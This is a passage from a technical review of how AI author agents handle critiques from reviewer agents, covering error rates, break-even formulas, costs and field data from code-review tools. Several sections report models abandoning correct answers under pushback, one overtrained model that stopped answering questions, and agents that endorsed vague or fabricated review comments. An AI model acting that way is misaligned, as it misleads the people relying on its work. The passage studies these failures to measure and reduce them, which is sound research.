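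Bui also tried making the record binding, by keeping every claim with a confidence of at least 0.75 whatever the critic said. Balanced accuracy fell from between 0.56 and 0.77, when the record was only a guide, to about 0.50 on all four models tested. An author who ignores every critique would get the same score, and an evaluator who looked only at false reversals would have missed the drop.

All of these results call for caution because every model was a Gemini model, the critics were simulated, and Bui chose the confidence thresholds by hand. Of the 85 main comparisons, 25 were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Bui lists the patch-review result and the improved pass rate on drafts among those 25, but does not list the balanced-accuracy gains on the 476 hints.

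### Training on one error or both

Training can go wrong in the same way as prompting. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had pairs of models argue about trivia questions, then used the dialogues to train three versions of each of several models. One version learned only from cases where it should resist, another only from cases where it should give in, and a third from a balanced set. The models are now old, but few experiments show the effect of one-sided training as clearly. The critics in the balanced test were other agents, not simulated users.

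| Llama 3.1 70B | Kept a right answer | Adopted the right answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Trained only to accept | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Trained only to resist | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Trained on both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist left the 70B model almost unable to accept a correction and didn't improve its resistance. It improved resistance on the two smaller models but cut their acceptance from about 60% to about 20%. Training only to accept raised the 70B model's acceptance by 5 points but lowered its resistance by 13. Training on both raised both rates on the two Llama models. On Mistral 7B, it doubled resistance but lowered acceptance by 6 points.

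A test that measured only resistance to challenges would have missed the damage done by training a model only to resist. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also asked the models "Are you sure?" after each answer. The untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The version trained only to resist lost just 0.4 points, but its accuracy before the challenge was already down to 43.9%. In some training runs, it had stopped answering questions.

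For one of the smaller models, whether the balanced version gave in depended almost entirely on how probable the model itself found its own answer and the proposed alternative. A confident tone made no significant difference. This is what one would hope for from better judgement, but an author that judges by plausibility will also refuse a valid critique that it finds implausible.

Two years later, Dong and colleagues moved the threshold on its own. They adjusted models' internal activations to shift their readiness to act, then trained each of four models to imitate its adjusted copy. Readiness changed, with no significant change in discernment. On outside benchmarks, accuracy rose for models that had been too cautious and fell for those that had been too ready to act. Training on correct answers raised discernment but also moved the threshold. Developers could use both methods on authors,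 but they would first need to know whether the author's problem is its threshold or its judgement.

### Ceilings and the case for a single score

Three safeguards stop a stubborn or compliant author from passing as a good judge, and all of them take little effort. The evaluator reports both error rates with their denominators, runs the same test on an author that ignores every critique and one that accepts every critique, and sets a maximum for each error rate before seeing any results.

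If the evaluator scores acceptance directly, the accept-all and ignore-all reference authors should both have a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%. Any other figure means there is a mistake in the scoring, such as judging acceptance by what the author says for one kind of critique and by what it edits for the other. If the evaluator scores outcomes instead, the ignore-all author still gets 50%, but the accept-all author may get much less, because complying with a valid critique doesn't guarantee a repair. The accept-all result then shows how much of a protocol's wrongful rejection rate might be failed repair.

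A ceiling on each error rate prevents a protocol from offsetting a high rate of one error with a low rate of the other. With both ceilings at 15%, X fails on wrongful acceptance, Y fails on wrongful rejection, and Z passes. The ceiling should apply to the upper end of the confidence interval, since a small test can produce a low rate by luck. If Z made 10 errors on 100 invalid critiques, the upper end would be about 18%, and the evaluator couldn't yet say that Z met the standard. With 30 errors on 300, it would be about 14%, below the ceiling.

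There is still a reasonable case for a single score. To rank hundreds of prompts automatically, someone needs one number, because two error rates often leave no clear winner. A team also has to choose one protocol, so it will weigh the errors against each other whether or not it writes the weights down. Balanced accuracy is a decent choice because it is simple, gives the two reference strategies no advantage, and doesn't change with the mix of critiques.

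However, weighting both errors equally is still a choice, and few teams would make it deliberately. Bui points out in an appendix that a method with better balanced accuracy can still do more harm, depending on how harmful each kind of error is. An automated search for the highest score may also find a threshold that suits the test set without getting any better at judging critiques.

It is better to use the single score last. The evaluator removes every protocol that exceeds a ceiling, then ranks the rest by balanced accuracy and publishes *H*, *F*, d′ and c next to it. Sometimes the ranking is unnecessary. Z makes fewer wrongful acceptances than X and no more wrongful rejections. It also makes fewer wrongful rejections than Y and no more wrongful acceptances, so it beats both under any weights. Choosing between X and Y is harder because it depends on how often the reviewer is right and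 how serious each kind of mistake is.

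## The mix of critiques and the weight of each error

A protocol that makes authors hard to persuade suits a team whose reviewer is often wrong, while one that makes them readier to accept critiques suits a team whose reviewer is usually right. The critique mix, meaning the shares of valid and invalid critiques, can therefore determine which protocol scores better in a test.

In Bui's experiment, a simulated user gave mistaken criticism of 75 sound professional drafts and valid criticism of 25 flawed ones. Ordinary agents broke 41 of the sound drafts and fixed 24 of the flawed ones, so 58 of the 100 passed. Agents with an early claim record broke 9 and fixed 23, so 89 passed.

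An author who ignored every critique would have finished with 75 passing drafts, 17 more than the ordinary agents, because 75 were sound to begin with. That is also more than the agents that wrote their record after reading the criticism (65) and those whose early record left out the confidence figures (66).

The ignore-all author does well here only because three quarters of the critiques were mistaken. The table below varies that share while keeping each method's rates of breaking and fixing drafts the same.

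| Share of criticism that is mistaken | Ordinary agents | Agents with claim record | Ignore-all author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% pass | 92% pass | 5% pass |
| 25% | 83% | 91% | 25% |
| 50% | 71% | 90% | 50% |
| 75% (as tested) | 58% | 89% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% | 88% | 90% |

Each strategy does best in some part of the table. The claim record does best over the widest range and is never far behind elsewhere, which is a better argument for it than its 31-point lead in the original test.

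The pooled figures also hide large differences between models. These are the numbers of drafts that passed out of 20, where an ignore-all author would always get 15:

| Gemini model | Ordinary | With claim record |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 6 | 19 |
| 3.5 Flash | 5 | 15 |
| 3.6 Flash | 12 | 18 |
| 3.8 Flash | 16 | 19 |
| 4.0 Argon | 19 | 18 |

The ordinary 3.5 Flash agent broke all 15 sound drafts and fixed all 5 flawed ones, as would an author who accepted every critique and edited perfectly. Argon broke no sound drafts without the claim record and one with it. The three older models therefore account for most of the claim record's advantage. Argon showed no sign of benefiting from the record, although 20 drafts are too few to rule out a benefit.

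### The break-even rule

Suppose every piece of work receives one critique, which is valid if the work is flawed and invalid if it is correct. Let *a* be the share of work that is correct before review, *r* the repair rate and *k* the damage rate. By the earlier equation for the change in accuracy, responding to critiques helps only if

*a* < *r* / (*r* + *k*)

For the ordinary agents, *r* is 0.96 and *k* is 0.547, which puts the break-even point at 64%. For agents with a claim record, it is 88%. In the test, 75% of the drafts were sound, so responding to criticism made the ordinary agents' work worse overall but improved the work of agents with a claim record.

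Lee states the rule in this form. Reitich (2026) derives the same condition in *Correction and Corruption* and notes that Liu and Meng (2026) independently defined the same two rates for a model of repeated self-revision. Liu and Meng's model implies the same threshold. If *r* and *k* stayed constant from round to round, accuracy would settle at *r*/(*r* + *k*) whatever its starting point, so an author that starts above that level would lose accuracy by continuing to revise.

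Reitich writes the rule in terms of odds, which makes it easier to see how demanding it becomes for a good author:

*r* > *k* × *a* / (1 − *a*)

At 75% accuracy, the repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate for accuracy to rise. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times the damage rate, so even an author that repairs every error will lose accuracy if it damages more than about 5% of its correct work. In an older experiment that Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and its score fell from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so even if GPT-4 had repaired them all, spoiling ten correct answers would have lowered its score.

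A model can even improve on both rates and get a worse result. Lee used simulated users to challenge OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, on two sets of multiple-choice questions:

| | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC-Challenge (science) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 19.7% | 12.8% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Accuracy before the challenge | 59.0% | 76.6% |
| Break-even accuracy | 63.1% | 74.2% |
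| Change in accuracy | +2.2 points | −1.2 points |

OLMo handled challenges better on the science questions, but it also had more right answers that a challenge could overturn. Both changes in accuracy are small enough that they could be due to chance, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the arithmetic than as evidence about OLMo.

A team can also use the rule to predict whether a step is worth running. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions to arithmetic problems written by Mistral, a weaker model on this task. Rates estimated from two samples of problems correctly predicted that this would reduce accuracy at every level of difficulty in a third sample. Average accuracy would have stayed at 84.9% without the step, but fell to 64.9% when it was always used. The effect was easy to predict because the harm was so large, and Llama was reading another agent's solutions rather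 than critiques of its own solutions.

In Bui's and Lee's tests, the simulated user challenged every piece of work. A real reviewer approves some work without comment, so the author doesn't risk damaging that work by responding to a critique. Responding therefore helps only if *q*, the invalid share of the critiques the author receives, is below *r*/(*r* + *k*).

### Better authors receive more invalid critiques

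The invalid share depends on both the author and the reviewer. Let *w* be the share of work that is flawed, *s* the share of flawed work in which the reviewer finds fault (its detection rate) and *f* the share of correct work in which it finds fault (its false-alarm rate). Then

*q* = (1 − *w*)*f* / [(1 − *w*)*f* + *ws*]

The invalid share is the number of critiques of correct work divided by the total number of critiques. In Tanveer's experiment with olympiad problems, the same model wrote the answers and reviewed them. As reviewer, it faulted 41 of 48 wrong answers and 18 of 52 right ones, so *w* was 0.48, *s* was about 0.85, *f* was about 0.35, and the invalid share was 31%. If the author model improved until only 10% of its answers were wrong, and *s* and *f* stayed the same, the invalid share would rise to 79%, because the reviewer would have more correct work to misjudge and fewer real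 errors to find.

The result is very different for a reviewer with few false alarms. The cross-family reviewer in the same experiment faulted 27 of the 48 wrong answers and only one of the 52 right ones. The share of its critiques that are invalid would rise from 4% to 24% as the author improved. That forecast is very uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 10%, in which case about 60% of its critiques of the improved author would be invalid.

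Suppose an author gets 90% of its work right. At these shares, 79% of the self-reviewer's critiques would be invalid. That is above the break-even point of 64% for ordinary agents in Bui's drafts, but below the 88% for agents with a claim record. Revision would therefore lower the share of correct work to about 81% for ordinary agents and raise it to about 94% for agents with a record. With the cross-family reviewer, revision would raise it for both, to about 94% and 95%. The exact numbers mean little, because the calculation takes author rates from simulated users criticising reports and reviewer rates from agents checking mathematics. But it suggests that a strict contest protocol is most useful to a team with a poor reviewer, and that finding a better reviewer may help as much.

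The formula treats every critique of flawed work as valid, which understates the invalid share, and every critique of correct work as invalid, which overstates it. It also holds the reviewer fixed while the author improves. If one model does both jobs, it usually improves at both, so the invalid share may rise more slowly or even fall.

The author's repair rate may also vary. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three older models that corrected their own answers without outside help. The most accurate, a DeepSeek model with 94% of its answers right, corrected only 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8%, and a Claude model 29.1%. This is possibly because a strong model's remaining errors are the hard ones. DeepSeek also had few errors to correct, so its rate is imprecise. At DeepSeek's accuracy and repair rate, a model would become less accurate overall if it changed more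 than about 1.1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

### What field figures measure

Records from software projects give some idea of how often reviewer agents are wrong in practice. These critiques go mostly to human developers, so the records don't show how an agent author would respond.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied comments by CodeRabbit, a widely used review agent, on 239 open-source projects. Of the 31,073 comments that received a reply, developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, and the rest started a discussion. Whether developers accepted a comment is a poor measure of its validity, because many of the rejected comments were right about the code. One developer turned down a request for error handling because the code was only a prototype, and others had chosen a simpler design on purpose or preferred their own style. Lin and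 colleagues classify 58.0% of the rejected comments as invalid, which is 32.7% of all the comments with replies.

Even "invalid" here covers more than false claims about the work, since it includes 1,763 comments that developers considered out of scope and 822 that repeated something already dealt with. Without those, false positives make up 24.4% of the comments with replies. GPT-5.1 assigned most of the labels and agreed reasonably well with people on a sample of 297. It classified each rejection by what the developer wrote, so the labels would miss any invalid comment that a developer accepted.

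A bigger limitation is that developers replied to only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments. They may have fixed the problems that many of the others raised, or ignored them. The share of invalid comments could be as low as 3% if every comment without a reply was valid, or above 90% if every one was invalid. Neither extreme is likely, but the range can't be narrowed from the replies alone.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, measured how often somebody marked a review agent's comment as resolved on GitHub. The rates were 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. Subtracting these rates from 100% doesn't give the share of invalid comments, because developers also leave comments unresolved for other reasons. The team read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. Developers had accepted the comment but not closed the thread in 114 of them,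 defended the code as an intentional design decision in 112, and called the suggestion incorrect in only 67 (14%).

DoorDash's DashBench comes closer to measuring validity, because people and a model judge examined the findings themselves. Across ten reviewer set-ups, between 14% (39 of 285) and 37% (187 of 509) of findings were not real. These rates still depend on which cases DoorDash chose, and it deliberately included clean code changes and changes that engineers later had to undo.

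The share of invalid findings also varied with severity. In the set-up that found the most real issues, all of the critical findings were real, as were 96% of the high-severity ones and 94% of the medium ones, but only 65% of the low-severity ones. An author using that reviewer would have good reason to be more sceptical of minor complaints than of serious ones.

A team can also change the mix by changing the reviewer's instructions. Pereira and colleagues had two models review the same code changes, first in a single pass and then with instructions to look for bugs they had missed. With the added instructions, GPT-5.2 found 33% of the known bugs, up from 27%, but the share of its comments that a judge called noise rose from 16% to 34%. GPT-5-mini found 28% of the bugs, up from 18%, and its share of noise rose from 26% to 52%.

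| Source | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Comments that developers rejected, among those with a reply | 56.3% |
| Lin and colleagues | Comments that developers rejected as false, redundant or out of scope, among those with a reply | 32.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Comments that developers called incorrect, among sampled discussions of unresolved comments | 14.3% |
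| DoorDash | Findings that were not real, by reviewer set-up | 13.7–36.7% |
| Pereira and colleagues | Comments that were wrong, irrelevant or insignificant, by model and instructions | 16.4–52.3% |

None of these figures gives a share of invalid critiques that holds everywhere, and reviewers differ too much for an average to be useful. The figures also go out of date. The share of CodeRabbit's comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month over two years. An evaluator without data from the team's own reviewer could reasonably test mixes from 10% to 50% invalid, and go higher for a strong author with a reviewer that raises many false alarms.

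### Putting a cost on each error

The break-even rule treats a broken requirement and an unrepaired flaw as equally bad. To weigh them differently, let *F* be the wrongful acceptance rate, *M* the wrongful rejection rate, *C*(break) the cost of accepting an invalid critique and *C*(miss) the cost of refusing a valid one. The expected loss per critique is

loss = *q* · *F* · *C*(break) + (1 − *q*) · *M* · *C*(miss)

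Bui uses a version of this formula that fixes *q* at one half. If the two errors also have equal weight, ranking protocols by loss gives the same order as ranking them by balanced accuracy. The formula leaves out the cost of running the protocol.

Bui's results are outcomes, so the natural inputs are the damage rate for *F* and the share of valid critiques that didn't lead to a repair for *M*. For the drafts, *F* was 54.7% for ordinary agents and 12.0% with a claim record, while *M* was 4% and 8%. The claim record has the lower loss if

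*q* / (1 − *q*) > (8% − 4%) / (54.7% − 12.0%) × *C*(miss) / *C*(break)

At equal costs, that means any invalid share above 9%. If a miss costs ten times as much as a break, the invalid share has to be above 48%. Adding the ignore-all author gives the full ranking:

| Cost of a miss compared with a break | Ordinary agents best | Claim record best | Ignore-all author best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | *q* below 1% | 1–43% | above 43% |
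| Equal | below 9% | 9–88% | above 88% |
| Ten times | below 48% | 48–99% | above 99% |

These flip points are less precise than they look, because the two methods' repair counts differ by only one trial in 25. If agents with a claim record had fixed one more draft, they would have matched the ordinary agents on repairs and won at every mix and every weighting of the two errors. If they had fixed one fewer, the flip point when misses are weighted more heavily would have moved from 48% to 65%. Ordinary agents clearly broke far more sound drafts, but how many repairs are lost by avoiding that damage is still largely unknown.

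The flip point can also vary widely between kinds of work. On the open-ended SycEval questions, the claim record reduced damage but lost many more repairs. If both errors are weighted equally, it would have the lower loss only when the share of mistaken challenges exceeded 48% for 3.8 Flash and 82% for 3.5 Flash, with the thresholds for the other three models in between. So if 30% of challenges were mistaken, which is plausible for many reviewers, the claim record would be the better choice for the drafts but not for these questions.

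It is hard to say how much weight each error should get. If a test suite runs after every revision, it will catch many broken requirements before they do harm, so missing a flaw is the bigger worry. If the reviewer's complaints are mostly minor and the author's code is already in use, breaking something is probably worse. A team can start from severity weights like DoorDash's. If breaking a requirement is as bad as missing a medium issue, then missing a critical issue is four times as bad and missing a low one is half as bad. For the drafts, the flip point between ordinary agents and the claim record would then be 27% for critical issues and 4% for low ones. Averaged over all the real issues in DashBench, a miss would be about 1.1 times as bad as a break, so weighting the two errors equally may be a fair starting point for similar work.

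The weights given to wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection are partly guesses, but an evaluator can avoid defending one exact ratio by showing how much the ratio would have to change before a different protocol scored best.

### Reweighting a test result

It is best to test on equal numbers of valid and invalid critiques and then calculate the loss for several plausible mixes. A test that copies the expected mix usually measures one error rate poorly, even though it seems more realistic. In Bui's drafts, for example, only a quarter of the critiques were valid. Agents with a claim record fixed 92% of the flawed drafts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 99%. If 10% of critiques were invalid, the calculated loss would depend mostly on that uncertain estimate.

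The evaluator should then report the share of invalid critiques at which the protocols' ranking flips, for at least three ratios of the two error weights, and how much that share changes within the uncertainty of the error rates. Readers whose reviewer produces a different mix of valid and invalid critiques can look up which protocol ranks higher for their mix. If one protocol ranks higher across the whole plausible range, the exact mix doesn't matter.

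Reweighting assumes that only the numbers of valid and invalid critiques change, and that an author responds to each kind as it did in the test. The assumption fails if the new critiques are harder to judge. Reitich measured a similar effect using arithmetic problems at five levels of difficulty, where one model again read another's worked solution. Rates pooled over all the levels predicted final accuracy to within 0.8 points on average when the mix of levels stayed the same. When Reitich put all the weight on one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points, but the error on the worst level still averaged nearly 10 points.

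An evaluator can do the same for critiques by grouping them, for example by severity or type of claim, keeping separate error rates for each group, and reweighting the groups. Groups that matter are hard to find. Reitich's arithmetic problems had known difficulty levels, but ordinary school mathematics questions do not. Six visible features, including a question's length and how many numbers it contained, explained little of the variation in how often a model gained or lost a right answer.

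A different reviewer can also change the error rates. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when given only the task and its program, and 100 when also given material from Mistral. The programs, instructions and tests were the same both times. Nobody had criticised the programs, but a reviewer's critique is also extra material from another model, and there is no reason to expect its effect on the author to be the same for every reviewer.

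So a team that replaces its reviewer can't just put a new value of *q* into the old loss formula. The new reviewer may make fewer false claims but argue for them better, which would lower the invalid share and raise wrongful acceptance. An instruction to look harder for bugs could raise the invalid share and lower wrongful acceptance if many of the extra complaints are easy to dismiss. A stronger author would probably receive valid critiques about subtler flaws. Such critiques are easier to reject by mistake, and the flaws are harder to repair.

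The evaluator can check whether reweighting is safe by using a small sample of the new reviewer's critiques. The evaluator labels them as valid or invalid, runs the author on them and checks the two error rates against those from the balanced test. If the rates are close, the reweighted losses are a reasonable forecast. If they clearly differ, the evaluator needs to rerun the comparison with the new reviewer's critiques. With 50 valid and 50 invalid critiques, the check would probably detect a rise in wrongful acceptance from 10% to 40%, but it could easily miss a rise from 10% to 15%.

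## Running costs and live disputes

The loss formula includes a protocol's weighted errors but not its running costs. It also assumes fixed error rates, although a live reviewer can change them by responding to the author.

### What a contest consumes

A contest uses five things that an evaluator should record separately:

- Tokens, both written and read. Reading grows with each round, because the agents usually go over the work and the whole exchange again.
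- Model calls, including failed ones.
- Tool runs, such as running a test suite again to check an objection.
- Delay, meaning the time until the author can hand in its work.
- Human attention, if a person settles disputes or checks the results.

A protocol with more agents doesn't always take longer to run. MARS uses five agents, but its three reviewers work at the same time, so a round of review takes about as long as one review followed by the meta-review. Qiu and Gill's Adversarial Review uses only three agents, but its reviewer and critic take turns for up to five rounds, so the author agent may wait for ten calls in a row before it edits anything.

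In Tanveer's first run, a provider's rate limit cut off 29% of the cross-family reviews, so the final experiment used shortened inputs.

To find out whether a contest protocol is worth having, an evaluator keeps the reviewer and compares the protocol with revising by default. Comparing review with no review tests whether the reviewer is worth having.

### Cost per additional correct answer

The simplest measure divides the extra cost per task by the rise in the share of correct work. Tanveer reports exact token counts for the 100 olympiad problems:

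| Reviewer | Tokens per task | Extra tokens | Gain in accuracy | Tokens per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 668 | – | – | – |
| Same model as the author | 2,207 | 1,539 | 6 points | about 25,600 |
| Cross-family | 3,511 | 2,844 | 12 points | about 23,700 |
| Weak | 1,353 | 685 | 0 | undefined |

With the cross-family reviewer, each additional correct answer took 2,844 / 0.12 = 23,700 tokens, roughly 18 times the 1,285 or so the author used per correct answer when working alone. The extra tokens may still be worthwhile, because the problems left to fix are ones the author has already got wrong.

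The two defined ratios look almost equal, but neither is precise. The 95% interval for the cross-family reviewer's gain runs from about 6 to 20 points, so its ratio could be anywhere from 14,000 to 45,000 tokens. The interval for self-review includes zero, so its ratio has no upper limit. Evaluators should therefore publish the gain and its interval next to the ratio.

The ratio also doesn't show how the gain came about. Self-review gained 6 points by repairing nine answers and damaging three, but repairing six and damaging none would have given the same ratio. Token prices also differ between models and between input and output tokens, so a team that mixes models should also give the cost in money.

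### The same budget without a reviewer

A protocol may beat a single attempt only because it uses more computation. A fairer comparison is with repeated attempts that use as many tokens but no review. In Tanveer's experiment, a problem with cross-family review took 3,511 tokens, enough for the author model to make five attempts alone and submit its most common answer.

Tanveer didn't run that baseline, and it isn't obvious which side would have won. A vote removes occasional slips but not a mistake the author makes every time. A reviewer from another model family might catch that mistake. For code, the author needs another way to choose between attempts, such as the visible tests. It mustn't use the reference answer or the hidden tests, since a real team won't have them.

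The same gap makes two other gains hard to interpret. On the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, Qiu and Gill's protocol solved 75.2% and a single agent 71.6%, but the protocol used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Each of the 18 additional issues therefore took about as many extra tokens as 97 single attempts. Qiu and Gill point out that no other method they tested solved more issues with fewer tokens, but this is true of the best-scoring method in any comparison, and theirs didn't include repeated attempts.

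*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes an author agent and a critic agent that work on research problems in mathematics, with help from other models. The system solved six of nine problems in a challenge graded by expert referees, at about $350 per problem. A single query to GPT-5.5-Pro, the model behind both author and critic, solved four at about $12 per problem. The two additional solutions cost around $1,500 each. The same money would have paid for 29 queries per problem, though somebody would have had to pick out the right proof. With only nine problems, a difference of two could also be luck.

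A cheap instruction is another rival worth testing. Bui ran a version of the experiment with professional drafts that added the parts of the method one at a time. The counts below pool four Flash models, with simulated users as the critics:

| Method | Sound drafts broken | Flawed drafts not repaired | Drafts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 45 of 80 |
| Placebo instruction of similar length | 28 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 52 of 80 |
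| Rule to stand firm | 4 of 60 | 3 of 20 | 73 of 80 |
| Claim record and rule | 0 of 60 | 4 of 20 | 76 of 80 |

The rule needs no extra model call and accounts for 28 of the 31 additional drafts that passed with the claim record. On these drafts, a team would pay for the record to get three more passes, a difference that could be due to chance. The record may be worth its cost on work with many separate requirements, where Bui found larger advantages over the rule on some models.

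### Cost next to both error rates

Combining tokens and errors into one total requires deciding how many tokens count as much as one error, and any choice will be hard to defend. A table can show them side by side instead. Bui's study of mixed feedback has the figures for such a table. Simulated users sent agents mistaken complaints and valid bug reports in equal shares while the agents were still coding. The study ran 80 trials per method across four Flash models.

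| Method | False reversals | Valid reports not fixed | Tasks passed | Extra tokens per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 12.8% | 44.4% | 35 of 80 | 0 |
| Confidence check after reading the complaint | 7.9% | 59.0% | 21 of 80 | 423 |
| Claim record only when unsure | 11.1% | 53.8% | 29 of 80 | 2,702 |
| Majority vote over three responses | 5.7% | 69.4% | 22 of 80 | 4,236 |
| Claim record before every reply | 12.1% | 60.9% | 22 of 80 | 17,527 |

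Writing a record before every reply did worse in every column than writing one only when unsure, so a team could drop it without deciding how to weigh the columns. The gaps in the error columns are small enough to be chance, but the gap in tokens isn't. Compared with ordinary agents, the other methods all reduced false reversals but left more real bugs in place. Ordinary agents also passed the most tasks and used no extra tokens, so on these figures the alternatives make sense only for a team that strongly wants to avoid false reversals.

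Once a team has used a table to narrow the choice, it can ask how many tokens an additional correct answer would have to be worth to change that choice. In Tanveer's experiment, for example, cross-family review is worth using instead of a single attempt if an additional correct answer is worth more than about 23,700 tokens. This threshold is easier to discuss than a weighted total because people can disagree about the value of a correct answer without disputing the measurements.

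The token column also leaves out tool runs. Bui tested another method that told agents to rerun the relevant tests before responding. The column lists zero extra tokens for this method because it writes no record, but its tool runs take time and may cost money.

### Writing a record only when unsure

Under the selective method, the agent estimates the probability that its current work is correct and complete before the user's reply arrives. If the estimate is at least 0.9, the agent writes no record and handles the reply as usual. Otherwise, it writes the full claim record first. This cut record tokens by 85%, from 17,527 to 2,702 per trial. The percentage saved over a whole coding session would be smaller, because the 85% applies only to the record.

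Bui also reports that the selective method fixed more real bugs than ordinary agents on Gemini 3.8 Flash, 17 of 23 against 12 of 23. This improvement could easily be chance (p = 0.22 on an unpaired exact test), and it didn't extend to 3.6 Flash, where the share of valid reports that led to a fix fell from 50% to zero. The selective method's record tokens fell by 67% on 3.8 Flash, less than the pooled figure.

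Repeating the experiment on 3.8 Flash showed that such results are unstable. Agents using the selective method passed 14 of 20 tasks in the first run and 7 of 20 in the second, while ordinary agents passed 11 and 12. The selective method was 15 percentage points ahead in the first run alone, but 5 points behind over both runs combined.

The confidence check may be part of the problem because it covers the whole patch. Bui found elsewhere that models judge a whole patch poorly, since one missed edge case makes it fail, but judge a single requirement much better. An overconfident agent will skip the record when it most needs one, so an evaluator should report error rates separately for cases with and without a record.

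### When short replies hide repairs

Saving tokens can also change a test's apparent result. Lee also ran the reply-length experiment described earlier on 1,000 general-knowledge questions instead of science questions, again using Qwen3-4B and a simulated user who gave no reasons.

| Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
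| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

With short replies, the challenge left accuracy flat or slightly lower (the interval runs from −3.3 to +0.6 points). With long replies, it clearly raised accuracy. The model also abandoned more of its right answers under the longer limit, which it didn't do on the science questions. If repairs count as accepted valid critiques, d′ rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and c falls from 1.3 to 0.6. The longer limit made the model better at telling when to change its answer and more likely to change it.

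A limit on reply length can distort a test even when few replies reach it. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, 6% of replies were cut off. The model abandoned 38.7% of right answers in those replies, compared with 12.4% in the replies it finished. The cutoff may not be the cause, because hard questions probably produce both long replies and doubtful answers. Evaluators should still report how many replies hit the limit under each protocol.

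This matters most when one protocol allows the author a longer reply than another. An author that writes a claim record or a rebuttal has more tokens to work through the problem, and might have improved just as much with those tokens and no protocol. The neutral request described earlier is a good control for this too, if it allows an equally long reply. The token limit should also match the one the team will use, since a protocol that works at 1,024 tokens may fail at 96.

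### Fixed critiques and live reviewers

Fixed critiques allow the paired comparisons described earlier, but they don't show how a reviewer would react to the author's reply. A live reviewer may withdraw a valid point after a confident reply, insist on an invalid one, or drop the invalid one and raise a new objection. A protocol's real error rates depend on those reactions.

Allowing a reviewer to raise new critiques after a refusal can increase wrongful acceptances even if the author's error rate stays the same. Suppose an author wrongly accepts 10% of invalid critiques. If the reviewer raises one, the chance of a wrongful acceptance is 10%. If the reviewer answers each refusal with another invalid critique, up to four in all, the chance of at least one wrongful acceptance rises to 34%, assuming the author judges each independently. The evaluator should therefore report errors per piece of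 work as well as per critique.

In a live test, each new claim needs its own label and a record of how the dispute ended, but a repeated claim doesn't count as a new critique. If the reviewer withdraws a valid critique and the author leaves the flaw in place, the protocol has produced a wrongful rejection. The record should show both that the author argued against a true claim and that the reviewer gave up on it.

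Most teams will need both kinds of test. They can first compare protocols on fixed critiques, then run a smaller live test to see whether the ranking stays the same when reviewers can reply.

### When agents agree too easily

In Adversarial Review, a critic checks the reviewer's review for false complaints and missed bugs before the author edits anything. The reviewer and critic exchange messages until they agree or reach the limit on rounds. This method had the highest pass rate of six methods on programming problems, at 87%.

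The plain protocol did badly when Qiu and Gill scored the content of the reviews. On 100 real pull requests, a model judge compared the agents' comments with those of human reviewers. The score was F1, which combines the share of the agents' comments that matched human comments with the share of human comments the agents found. The plain protocol scored 0.457, below a single reviewer agent (0.495), MARS (0.501) and two independent reviewer agents (0.503).

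Qiu and Gill traced this to the pressure to agree. Agreement led to both wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance. In the dispute described earlier, the critic dropped a real bug. In another, the reviewer listed one real bug and several vague worries, and the critic endorsed them all and added a worry of its own. The judge classed three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

The remedy was to change the instructions so that the critic had to agree, disagree by citing specific code, or raise a concern it couldn't yet support. The reviewer then had to answer any concern by citing code that confirmed or refuted the bug. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested.

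This result is encouraging for requiring evidence in a dispute, but Qiu and Gill found the failures and measured the improvement on the same benchmark, so the new instructions may suit those pull requests unusually well. F1 also rises with similarity to human comments and doesn't count how many valid critiques an agent withdrew.

A dispute can also end in agreement on unnecessary work. In one SWE-bench task, the reviewer in the plain protocol asked what would happen if a user called a function separately, a case the issue hadn't mentioned. The critic didn't challenge the question. The author then added a new method and removed a stable setting, and the patch failed the hidden tests. A single agent without review had passed them with a smaller patch.

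### Challenging every criticism

In *DIAGPaper*, each reviewer agent looks for one kind of problem in a scientific paper, and an author agent contests each alleged weakness. The system drops weaknesses whose combined score for validity and evidence is too low. For one paper, 12 reviewers produced 36 weaknesses, of which 14 remained. If every dispute had run for the full three rounds, with one message from each side per round, the process would have taken 216 messages.

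On average, about 40% of the weaknesses survived the author's challenge. F1 against human criticisms that experts had judged valid rose from 45.19 without the challenge to 50.23 with it, so the challenge seems to remove more bad criticisms than good ones. But *DIAGPaper* doesn't report how many valid weaknesses the author argued away, so its wrongful rejection rate is unknown. Three doctoral students checked 50 weaknesses that no human reviewer had raised, but all 50 were ones the systems had kept. An evaluator would learn more about wrongful rejection by asking experts to judge a sample of the discarded weaknesses.

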